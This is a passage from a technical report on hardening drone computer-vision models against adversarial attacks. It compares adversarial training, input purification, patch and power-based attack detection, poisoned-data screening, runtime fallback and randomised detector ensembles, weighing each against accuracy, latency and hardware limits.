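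Fine-tuning is still practical because it uses so few images. At the measured speeds, 30 passes through 500 images would take between 40 minutes and a little over three hours. A force could plausibly do that between missions on a single GPU, although this would repair an existing detector, not train a new one from scratch.

Adversarial fine-tuning worked well on traffic signs. The attack had a median success rate of 72% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4% after the strongest adversarial version, which also reduced the detector's clean average precision by about a tenth. A milder version reduced clean precision by less than 1% and left the attack succeeding 7% of the time, so nearly all of the strongest version's accuracy loss came from lowering the attack's success rate by the last three percentage points.

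### How much clean accuracy models lose

Papers on adversarial training usually report a hardened model's clean accuracy but not that of an unhardened model of the same design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the two for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table covers the three benchmarks on which the attacker may change every pixel by a few levels: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes; and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

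| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel | Average clean accuracy lost | Best model: clean accuracy | Best model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 17.5 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The average loss was only 3.5 points on a fourth benchmark, which used a weaker attack on CIFAR-10. About half of the 186 comparisons use a figure for a similar design because nobody had published one for the exact design. Counting only exact matches reduces the average CIFAR-100 loss to 14 points. All the ImageNet comparisons are exact, so 8.5 points is the most dependable of these averages.

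That loss looks bigger when counted in mistakes. The unhardened ImageNet models misclassified about 18 images in 100 and the hardened ones about 27, nearly 50% more. An analyst checking the output of a surveillance drone would notice the extra mistakes on every flight, including the many on which nobody attacks the model. Yang and colleagues expect designers to skip hardening because it reduces accuracy on natural inputs, which are most of what a practical system receives.

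The accuracy loss from hardening has been shrinking. Hardened ImageNet models averaged 62.6% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. These are all tests of classifiers on civilian photographs, and a detector that looks for vehicles in infrared could lose more accuracy or less.

### Is the loss inevitable?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that robustness may be at odds with accuracy, and they prove that it is for a simple artificial problem. A classifier has to distinguish two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. One strong feature equals *y* 95% of the time and −*y* the rest of the time. There are also *d* weak features, each a random number with a mean of 3/√*d* times the label and a variance of 1. If *d* is 10,000, the mean is only 0.03 times the label, and the sign of any one weak feature matches the label just 51% of the time. In a photograph of a tank, the strong feature might be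 the shape of the turret, and the weak ones might be thousands of faint regularities in texture and shading.

The weak features become very informative when the classifier averages them, because the noise cancels out. The average has a mean of 3/√*d* times the label and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, so it lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Its sign is therefore right with probability

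$$\Phi(3) = 99.87\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 6/√*d* towards the wrong class, which is 0.06 if *d* is 10,000. The average moves to three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

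No other way of combining the features avoids the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − *e* has a robust accuracy of at most 19*e* against this attack. The maximum robust accuracy is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 19% at 99%. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum by 19 points.

The reason is that a classifier can't distinguish between two situations in which the strong feature indicates one class and the weak features indicate the other. In clean data, this happens when the strong feature is wrong, so a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by relying on the weak features in such cases. Under attack, it happens when the strong feature is right and the attacker has shifted the weak ones. More training data would not help the classifier tell the two situations apart.

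Yang and colleagues reply that real images are not like this. They measured the distance between differently labelled images as the largest difference in any one pixel. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair differed by 54 levels on the pixel scale, while the usual attack may change a pixel by at most 8. The other three image collections also had gaps at least three times the size of the usual attack, after the team set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

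From this they prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2*r* apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An attacker who changes an image by less than *r* leaves it within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the classification stays the same. The proof does not apply to the artificial problem because its weak features are normally distributed, so any value can occur in either class and the classes overlap.

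The proof does not show how to train such a classifier. The classifier measures distance to every possible image of a class, but a real training set contains only some of them. Two photographs of the same truck from different angles differ in most of their pixels, so a new photograph of a truck may well be closer to a stored photograph of something else. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated the objection. They write that even if a perfect classifier exists, the best current models may still owe part of their accuracy to weak features, and will lose that part when trained not to use them.

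Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for the remaining gap. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 99.8% of the clean images it had trained on but only 83.5% of new ones, and its robust accuracy was 50 points lower on the new images. Engineers have standard tools for treating this failure to generalise, and the team tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, with one version of adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary classifier, and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and clean accuracy stayed several points below that of an ordinary classifier.

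Later theoretical work attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the data. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that, for models whose loss is linear in the features, the trade-off comes entirely from features that an attacker can easily shift. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, also for a simplified model, that adding hard examples to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard cases but lowers robust accuracy on them. If these results hold more widely, engineers can change the trade-off by choosing the training data.

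### What more data and computing can buy

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and that extra computing improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained more than 200 models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from both. Most of the training pictures were synthetic. Their best model used 500 million of them, ten thousand times the size of the original training set, and had a clean accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%. Yang's ordinary classifier in 2020 had nearly the same clean accuracy and no robustness. Clean and robust accuracy had therefore risen together, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between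 them. But the best ordinary models reach a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so a buyer who chooses the robust model still gives up 5.8 percentage points.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They judged that the labelled object was no longer recognisable in 727 of them, some of which clearly showed a different object. If people are right on every picture the model got right, human accuracy under this attack is also about 90%. This weakens the argument from separation, because a change of 8 levels can alter how people would label some pictures, even if recorded pictures of different classes are 54 levels apart.

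At this attack size, some loss is probably inevitable, but much less than current models suffer. Most of the gap between 75% and 90% comes from methods, data and scale, as Yang and colleagues argued. Scale alone cannot feasibly close it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs. That estimate is very rough because it extends a trend across roughly nine powers of ten, and a better training method would change it.

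No such method had reached the leaderboard by mid-2026, though leaderboards can lag behind the field. The best robust accuracies that Bunzel lists in July 2026 all belong to models from 2024, and the CIFAR-10 record of 75.3% is less than two percentage points above Bartoldson's.

Armed forces may also find the data harder to get than civilian researchers do. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes one million synthetic CIFAR-style pictures that were filtered with a model trained on 940 million images. A military laboratory is unlikely to have anything comparable for infrared images of enemy vehicles. One possible consolation is that when Tsipras and colleagues trained with very few examples, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, because the attacked versions worked as extra data. The effect was clear on handwritten digits and weaker on photographs.

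### Larger networks

Robust accuracy depends on network size much more than clean accuracy does, according to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. To be robust, a network has to classify both the original image and slightly altered versions of it correctly, which generally takes more parameters. The four hardened ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern. The memory figures assume four bytes per parameter.

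| Classifier | Parameters | Memory | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 178 MB | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 346 MB | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 791 MB | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 786 MB | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The largest model has about 20 points more robust accuracy than the smallest and takes more than four times the memory. The four models have different designs, and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, so size is not the only cause.

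All four would fit in the memory of a Jetson or the FPGA module described earlier. Time per image is usually the bigger problem, and it tends to grow with the size of the network. The research quadcopter could tolerate a network four times as slow, but the nano-drone's chip was already too slow for its aircraft. A larger network also leaves less margin against latency attacks. In the earlier example with a 33-millisecond deadline, a network that took 30 milliseconds instead of 15 would halve the slowdown the system can tolerate, from a factor of 2.2 to 1.1.

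Engineers can avoid part of the increase in model size by training a smaller network for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a model half the size that is most efficient to train needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same result. They also trained a model with 79 million parameters using the same amount of computing as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller model reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point higher, and needed less than a third of the calculations per image. This is usually a good trade for armed forces, because the extra training happens once in a data centre and reduces the computing needed on every aircraft.

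In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, which studied models with mathematical guarantees, adding data without enlarging the model brought diminishing gains. But a larger model is not always more robust. *GRAPE* (2026) cites experiments in which shrinking the last stage of a network improved its robustness, and proposes starting with a small network and enlarging it during training. Engineers can also compress a large model after hardening it, as they have done with adversarially trained radar classifiers.

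### Attacks not seen in training

Adversarial training protects against the changes that the inner loop searches, with no guarantee against others. Nearly all the robust accuracies above are for small changes spread over the whole image. An adversarial patch on a roof falls outside that set because it is a large change in a small area. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of changes depends on the application, and Yang and colleagues concede that small pixel changes cover only a small part of what an attacker could do. If a supplier quotes a robust accuracy of 60%, a buyer therefore learns little about how well the model withstands patches, paint or nets.

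The protection from adversarial training can fail even for small changes if the attacker works under a different type of limit from the one used in training. The limit may apply to the largest change in any pixel, the sum of all the changes, or the square root of the sum of their squares. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under all three limits and reports that this exposes worst-case failures that are missed when only one is tested.

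Reznik and colleagues tested hardened classifiers on images even less like the training attacks. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, to search for pictures that two hardened classifiers confidently placed in different classes. The eight classes included military planes, container ships and garbage trucks. The search used only the classifiers' output scores, so it required no knowledge of their internals. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for pictures from a set of 1,008. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while each of the four classifiers predicted it about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

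That 50% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two classifiers give different answers on every picture by design. Exactly one of them matches the person's choice, so the four must average 50%. The researchers also tested 17 other hardened classifiers that they had not used to make the pictures. These matched people's choices 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The 14-point gap is the fairer measure of how far robustness to small pixel changes fails to carry over. An enemy would also struggle to stage such pictures in front of a drone.

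Engineers can respond by training on more kinds of attack, but this takes more computation. If each update includes *k* kinds with ten steps each, and the model then trains once on the worst result, the computation rises from about 11 to 10*k* + 1 times that of ordinary training, or 31 times for three kinds. Picking one kind at random for each update keeps the figure at 11, but the model then trains less on each kind. Allowing larger changes is no substitute for training on more kinds, because Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy falls as the training attack gets stronger. In the backdoor experiments by Dunnett and colleagues, the repair worked best with a limit of 8 levels and got worse at 32 for two of the three detectors.

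Training a detector to resist attacks with one aim can also weaken it against attacks with another. Dunnett and colleagues added terms to the training loss that push the correct class above the detection threshold and all other classes below it. On traffic signs, the strongest version of their method reduced the median success rate over all attacks from 18% to 4%, but for attacks that make an object disappear, the median rose from 14% to 25%. An enemy hiding vehicles wants them to go undetected, so a force that looked only at the overall figure would have chosen the detector that is easier to hide from.

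## Cleaning inputs, detecting attacks and falling back to simpler software

Engineers can also leave the model as it is and build the defence around it. They can clean each image before it reaches the model, or run an attack detector so that the system can ignore the model or switch to simpler software when the detector raises an alarm. Both approaches work even if the supplier keeps the model's internals secret, and neither requires retraining. Unlike adversarial training, most of these defences add computation on every frame.

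### Before or beside the model

The model cannot start on an image until purification has finished, so the delays add up:

$$T = t_{\text{camera}} + t_{\text{purify}} + t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{control}}$$

A detector can often run on a second processor at the same time as the model. If the system holds back the model's answer until the detector finishes, the slower of the two sets the delay, and *t*<sub>model</sub> becomes max(*t*<sub>model</sub>, *t*<sub>detector</sub>). If the system releases the answer immediately, the detector adds no delay, but the drone may act on a wrong answer before the detector raises an alarm.

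Using a second processor for purification raises throughput but does not shorten the delay for each image. In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) purify images on a Jetson's CPU while its GPU runs the model on earlier images. On the Orin Nano, purification takes 318 milliseconds and a ResNet-50 classifier takes 72, so each image takes 390 milliseconds in total. Running both processors at once yields about 3 results per second, compared with 14 without the defence. The team suggests purifying two to four images at once to keep the GPU busy. That helps only if the CPU has capacity to spare, and each image still takes at least 390 milliseconds.

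### Smoothing and compression

Attacks that change every pixel slightly often depend on fine detail. Averaging neighbouring pixels blurs that detail, and JPEG compression stores it less precisely. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a smoothing step that takes less than a second, followed by a much larger image-generating network that restores sharpness. When AutoAttack could change each pixel of ImageNet photographs by up to 8 levels, smoothing alone protected the classifier better than the large network alone, with 55.9% accuracy against 41.2%. Using both raised accuracy to 67.6%.

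These figures probably overstate the protection. The best adversarially trained ImageNet model on the public leaderboard keeps only 62.1% accuracy against changes half as large, and a smoothing filter is unlikely to do better against an attacker who accounts for the filter. The attack used in the test was therefore probably aimed at the classifier alone.

Simple filters can be very fast. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that a filter-based defence uses 0.03 gigabytes of memory and takes 0.4 milliseconds per image, which would fit easily within the 40 milliseconds available for each frame of video at 25 frames per second.

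The larger drawback of smoothing is shorter range, because it also removes detail that the model needs to recognise small or distant objects. A vehicle is half as many pixels wide at 1,000 metres as at 500. If a filter doubles the size of the smallest visible detail, the drone has to be about twice as close to see the vehicle equally well. It also has to be closer to detect obstacles. Halving the sensing distance from 20 to 10 metres would cut the safe speed of the drone in the earlier example from 13.2 to 9.0 m/s, even if the filter added no delay.

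### Finding and masking patches

Light smoothing does little against an adversarial patch, whose changes are large and confined to one area. Defences against patches therefore try to find the patch and then blur it or paint over it.

PatchBlock divides the image into windows 50 pixels wide and measures how much the pixel values in each window reveal about those in neighbouring windows. This measure, called mutual information, is unusually high around patches. The software then repeatedly splits the windows into groups and treats any window left alone after only a few splits as an outlier. It disrupts the attacker's pattern by simplifying the most unusual 1% of windows, keeping 85% to 90% of the variation in each.

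On the Orin Nano, a patch reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 84% to almost zero, and PatchBlock restored it to 78%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on clean images minimal but give no figure. Some loss is likely, because every image has a most unusual 1%, whether or not it contains a patch.

PatchBlock took 0.78 seconds to find people in larger images, 416 pixels across, on the bigger Jetson Orin and 1.38 seconds on the Orin Nano. Adding 1.38 seconds to a reaction time of 0.02 seconds would cut the example drone's safe speed from 14.0 to 8.8 m/s. In one test, a patch reduced the share of people detected to 14%, and the defence raised it to 93%. Those percentages correspond to 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The three patch designs in the study date from 2019 or earlier, so their designers could not have planned for PatchBlock.

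*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences on images of people. The table shows average precision across eleven object detectors for five of these defences against patches that hide a person. Without a defence, average precision was 30.7%.

| Defence | Method | Time per image | Mean precision | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
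| SAC | A small network outlines the patch | 0.04 s | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| NutNet | A generative model flags areas unlike ordinary images | 0.07 s | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| LGS | A filter smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes | 0.83 s | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| DIFFender | A diffusion model locates the patch | 12.2 s | 56.2% | 12.0% |
| PAD | A large segmentation model isolates the patch | 32.1 s | 76.1% | 41.0% |

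Slower defences did not reliably protect better. DIFFender took about 170 times as long as NutNet, and its precision was 20 points lower. Even the fastest defence took longer than the 40 milliseconds available per frame.

A defence can also do more harm than the patches. YOLOv7, a detector that resisted the patches fairly well by itself, had an average precision of 65.1% without a defence, 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender. In tests with printed patches, PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. It might also remove a vehicle in a bold camouflage pattern, even if the vehicle had no patch on it.

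Zheng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD held up well, partly because attackers struggle to calculate gradients through its large segmentation model. An attacker can beat LGS by training the patch with an added term that keeps its pixels smooth. The Australian team that hid cars from a drone already used such a term.

Natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, can also evade these defences. SAC gave practically no protection against the two kinds tested. But these patches were much weaker attacks, leaving undefended detectors with an average precision above 70%, compared with 34% to 44% for three conventional patch designs. A defence that forces an attacker to use a natural-looking patch therefore weakens the attack, even if it never finds the patch.

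Retraining a defence on a wider range of patches can also help, but a force can't count on it. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection of patches, average precision against a patch design outside that collection rose from 4% to 71%. A second defence, retrained in the same way, improved only from 18% to 22%.

### Regenerating the image

The kind of purification that needs the most computation replaces the whole image. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The software adds enough noise to the image to mask the attacker's changes, then runs the diffusion model until it has a clean picture. More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the original. With too much noise, the model may rebuild the object as something else, which is a serious fault when the task is to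 tell a civilian truck from a military one.

The running time depends mainly on the number of noise-removal steps, each of which is a full pass through a large network. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on an H100 GPU. DiffPure, an early method, used 100 steps and took 4.1 seconds per image, and a later one that repeats the process eight times took 47 seconds. NADD used 29 steps and took 1.08 seconds. DiffPure and NADD both needed about 40 milliseconds per step, so nearly all of NADD's speed advantage over DiffPure comes from using fewer steps. Memory is also an obstacle on small aircraft. *DRIFT* puts DiffPure's memory use at about 7 gigabytes, which is more than the FPGA module described earlier has and nearly all the memory of an 8-gigabyte Orin Nano.

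NADD needs fewer steps because it builds on a faster type of diffusion model. It can also add more noise than earlier methods because it repeatedly pulls the new picture back towards the original, though not so close that it recreates the attack. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 76.2% and its robust accuracy was 44.2% against changes of 4 levels. This is a record only against the older models in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, although they describe it as a record that includes adversarial training. The leaderboard's best adversarially trained model beats NADD on both measures. It is a larger network, but it runs only once per image.

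The protection also shrinks as the attacker takes more account of the defence. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, NADD's accuracy was:

- 85% when the attacker used a simple approximation in place of the diffusion model to calculate gradients
- 71% under AutoAttack
- 60% when the attacker used projected gradient descent and averaged its gradients over 20 random runs of the defence

Averaging matters because the defence adds different noise each time, so a change that works in one run may fail in the next. The strongest adversarially trained model of the same size in the comparison scored 63% under AutoAttack and 66% under projected gradient descent. Adversarial training's worst result was slightly better than the defence's, and it added no running time.

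Newer purification methods train a network to work in one or a few steps instead of dozens. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds per image and calls this real-time, but it is only 5 frames per second. *LightPure* (2024) reports real-time purification on a Jetson Orin Nano. Its published examples are CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels across, while an image 416 pixels across has 169 times as many pixels. One-step purification may suit a classifier that examines small cut-outs of suspected targets, but there is little evidence yet that an embedded computer can purify full video frames this way.

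### Detecting attacks from power use

A detector leaves the image unchanged, so it reduces accuracy on clean images only when it raises a false alarm. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) built one for microcontrollers, which have too little memory for the larger purification networks. Altered inputs activate a network's artificial neurons in unusual combinations, which slightly changes how much power the chip draws.

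The system measures power through a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line. Before deployment, engineers run the model on about 100 ordinary inputs of each class and record the power drawn during its last layer. They keep one recording per class as a template and calculate how closely the others match it. In use, the software does the following for each input:

1. Record the power drawn while the model's last layer runs.
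2. Filter out everything except a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's computing activity shows up.
3. Compare the result with the template for the class that the model has just predicted.
4. Raise an alarm if an ordinary input of that class would match so badly less than once in 100,000 times.

Paul and Zuzak ran 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers with models for handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands. AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The model took 0.96 milliseconds to run alone and 2.6 with AdvScan on the same chip, which is nearly three times as long but still far less than the duration of one video frame.

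Moving the check to a second microcontroller frees the first, but the recording then has to travel between them. The transfer and check together take 12.6 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 over a slow one. If the system doesn't wait for the result, a drone flying at 14 m/s covers 18 centimetres before the alarm with the fast connection and 12 metres with the slow one.

The detection rates are impressive, but the attackers were fairly weak. In one experiment, they knew the alarm threshold and reduced their changes to the input until the alarm stopped. In all 500 attempts with each attack method, by then the input no longer fooled the model. However, these attackers did not try the equivalent of the strongest attack on NADD, which would be to search for changes that fool the model and also imitate the normal power pattern.

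AdvScan also needs new recordings whenever the model or chip changes, and may need them as the hardware ages. Extending it to a Jetson would be difficult, because a module running several programs at once has a much noisier power supply.

### Screening training images for poison

Detection adds no delay in the field if it happens before training. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, presents a tool for finding poisoned images in training data for military object detectors. The tool uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learned from ordinary civilian photographs, so it reconstructs a strange printed pattern badly.

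The tool measures the average reconstruction error in every 25-by-25-pixel square of a 320-pixel image and takes the highest value. It flags the image if that value is high compared with those from a small set of clean images. For the military data, 99 clean images were enough, so checking them by hand takes little staff time.

Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and tested the tool on a portion of them, each once clean and once with a patch added. A randomly chosen patched image had a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one 94.1% of the time, compared with 90.2% for PAD's scores. The tool also needed much less computing. PAD would have taken more than a week to process the larger civilian datasets in full, and a competing method from factory inspection needed over 100 gigabytes of memory.

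The tool's main weakness is small patches. On civilian images, it did no better than chance when the patch was 10 pixels wide. In the team's tests with 30% of the training images poisoned, the most successful attack on the YOLOv10 detector used a 10-pixel patch and succeeded 39% of the time. This result casts doubt on the team's suggestion that such small patches may not poison a model effectively.

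That attack is less worrying because ordinary testing would reveal that the detectors also misclassified many clean images. Poisoning 30% of the data also means mislabelling 30% of it, and with 20% poisoned, the success rate never exceeded 10%. A stealthier attack that needed fewer poisoned images would be a harder test for the tool.

### False alarms

A false-alarm rate that seems low in laboratory tests can be unworkable on video. At 30 frames per second, a detector checks 108,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 0.1% produces 108 false alarms an hour, or about one every 33 seconds.

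Most alarms will then be false unless attacks are common. If a share *p* of frames contains an attack, the detector catches a share *r* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of clean frames (*f* = 0.1%), only 9% of its alarms are real. An operator who finds that most alarms are false will soon stop checking them.

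Even AdvScan's perfect record does not rule out this problem. When *n* tests on clean inputs produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If all 318,400 tests had used clean inputs, this limit would be about one in 100,000, or about one false alarm an hour at 30 frames per second. Many of the tests used attacks, so the real limit is higher.

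Engineers can require alarms on two frames in a row, which means waiting 33 milliseconds for the second frame. If errors on successive frames were independent, this would reduce 108 false alarms an hour to about one every nine hours. The real improvement is much smaller because successive frames show nearly the same scene, and a strange-looking roof that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next.

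False alarms do less damage in training data than on a drone, which has to respond to each one at once. If AutoDetect wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, a developer could discard them and lose little, or have someone check them without time pressure.

### Falling back to simpler software

Runtime assurance makes that response automatic. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a system with a high-performing machine-learning model, a less capable component that engineers know to be safe, and an overseer that chooses between them in real time. The overseer may check whether the input or the model's output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change to the input would change the output. Detectors like AdvScan could supply further evidence.

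The Department calls this "a trade-off between assurance and performance", and a dynamic one. Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy on every image, while runtime assurance gives up performance only when the simpler component is in control. If that happens for a share *s* of the time, average performance is

$$P = (1-s)\,P_{\text{model}} + s\,P_{\text{simple}}$$

False alarms therefore directly reduce how well the system performs in operation. Suppose a model finds 90% of vehicles, the simpler component finds 60%, and each alarm switches control to the simpler component for 10 seconds. With 108 non-overlapping false alarms an hour, the simpler component is in control 30% of the time, and the system finds 81% of vehicles on average. This loss of 9 percentage points is larger than adversarial training typically causes on ImageNet. With one false alarm an hour, the loss would be less than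 0.1 percentage points.

An enemy can also trigger the switch on purpose. A patch that fails to fool the model may still set off the detector, and a few printed sheets on the ground could keep a drone on its weaker software as long as they are in view.

The simpler component also has physical limits. The research quadcopter described earlier could fly no faster than 2.3 m/s with conventional mapping software. If that software took over from a fast neural network at 10 m/s, it might not react in time to stop the aircraft. The overseer has to switch while there is still room to slow down, or the drone has to fly more slowly all the time, which loses much of the benefit of the better model.

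The simpler component must also be ready whenever the overseer switches to it, so it takes up memory and often power even when idle. The Department advises testers to check the reliability of the overseer and the switch, and to check that the whole arrangement works within the available power and cooling. Sometimes the fallback is a human operator, who adds no weight to the aircraft but needs time to understand the situation. A drone cannot fall back on an operator if an enemy has jammed its radio link.

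## Running several models or many passes on each input

A fallback to simpler software works only if the system detects the attack first. An ensemble of several models doesn't need to detect the attack, because the attack has to fool most or all of the models at once. Other defences run one model many times on altered copies of the input, and some of these come with a mathematical guarantee. Every extra pass takes about as long as the first, so these are among the slowest defences to run on a drone.

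### Why repetition protects, and why it is slow

An adversarial patch exploits the parameters of the detector that the attacker trained it against. A detector with other parameters relies on somewhat different details in the image, and the patch may leave enough of them intact. Suppose a patch hides an object from any one detector with probability *q*, and the system reports an object if at least one of its *K* detectors finds it. If the detectors failed independently, the patch would succeed with probability

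$$q^K$$

If an attack fools each detector 73% of the time (*q* = 0.73) and the detectors fail independently, it would fool all ten only 4% of the time. But detectors that learn from the same images share many weaknesses. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ten detectors that differed only in their parameters. A patch that hid stop signs from the ordinary detector 73% of the time fooled all ten 61% of the time.

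The time per frame grows in proportion to the number of passes:

$$T = K\,t_{\text{pass}} + t_{\text{merge}}$$

A data-centre GPU can shorten this by processing several copies at once, but a small embedded GPU has little spare capacity. Energy per frame also grows with *K*, and so does memory if the models are separate.

### Generating new detectors for every frame

AdROD, published in August 2026, is a defence for civilian self-driving cars, partly funded by DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation. It generates ten new detectors for every frame, so an attacker cannot know which detectors an adversarial patch will have to fool.

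The detectors come from a hypernetwork, a network that takes random numbers and outputs the parameters of another network. A standard hypernetwork for this detector, a small version of YOLO, would need 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD instead keeps the ordinary detector and generates only small changes to it. If Θ is the matrix of parameters in one layer, the new matrix is

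$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

where *B* has only four columns and *A* only four rows. For a layer of 512 by 512 parameters, the hypernetwork then has to generate 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. This cuts the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters. Together with the ordinary detector it takes up roughly 70 megabytes, while ten separate detectors would take up 290.

The software also scrambles the image differently for each detector. It divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffles the pixels within each block, in an order set by the same random numbers. The shuffling breaks up the fine pattern of the patch, but each detector has learned to work with its own order. Training took about 10 hours on one GPU and used only ordinary images, with no examples of attacks.

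| Version | Attack success rate on stop signs | Average precision on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 72.8% | 56.2% |
| Ordinary detector with shuffled images | 83.4% | 13.2% |
| Ten detectors with different parameters | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Ten detectors with different shuffling | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Ten detectors with both | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| The same, with selective merging | 19.5% | 54.1% |

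The formula for independent detectors gives a success rate of 19.5% for about five detectors and 61.3% for only one and a half. A badly diversified ensemble therefore wastes much of its computing.

The first five versions report anything that any detector finds, so they also include every detector's false detections. Selective merging removes most of these. The software keeps all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. It keeps a lower-confidence box only if it is among the ten on which the detectors disagree most. Disagreement suggests a real object because a patch tends to suppress an object in some detectors but not others, while ordinary false detections get similar scores from all of them. Finally, the software adds the ordinary detector's results on the unshuffled image.

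Wu and colleagues tested this version against ten kinds of patch on stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars. The patches' success rates were 38% to 91% against the ordinary detector and 9% to 29% against AdROD. A detector hardened by adversarial training on stop-sign patches did slightly better than AdROD on stop signs and took no extra time to run, but patches still hid people and cars from it in 50% to 68% of images. An armed force that knows exactly which objects and patches to expect may therefore be better off with adversarial training.

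AdROD's results against printed patches were more mixed. As a car approached a stop sign on a private road, the ordinary detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres away. AdROD cut the attack's average success rate over the whole approach to 2.5%. In recordings from an outside vehicle-security competition, where a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller, two patches succeeded 72% and 76% of the time against the ordinary detector, and 22% and 31% against AdROD.

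The team also simulated attackers who knew everything except the random numbers. These attackers generated their own detectors and trained a patch against them, which raised the success rate only from 19.5% to 25.7%. They seem to have had trouble training the patch, which weakens this evidence for the defense. When they used ten generated detectors instead of two, the patch's success rate against even the ordinary detector fell from 62% to 22%. An attacker with more computing power or a better training method might succeed much more often.

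Some systems may also need fewer than ten detectors. With Faster R-CNN, a slower type of detector, two generated detectors cut the attack's success rate from 64% to 9%, and adding more brought no clear gain.

### Delay in metres

Wu and colleagues express the running time of each defence as a multiple of one pass through the ordinary detector. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older embedded module, AdROD takes as long as 13.1 passes and runs at 5.4 frames per second, so one pass takes about 14 milliseconds. The times and distances in the table are calculated from this 14-millisecond figure and do not appear in the paper. Each distance is how far a drone flying at 20 m/s travels while the computer processes one frame.

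| Defence | Passes | Time per frame | Distance at 20 m/s | Clean average precision | Attack success, stop sign | Attack success, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 14 ms | 0.3 m | 56.2% | 73% | 91% |
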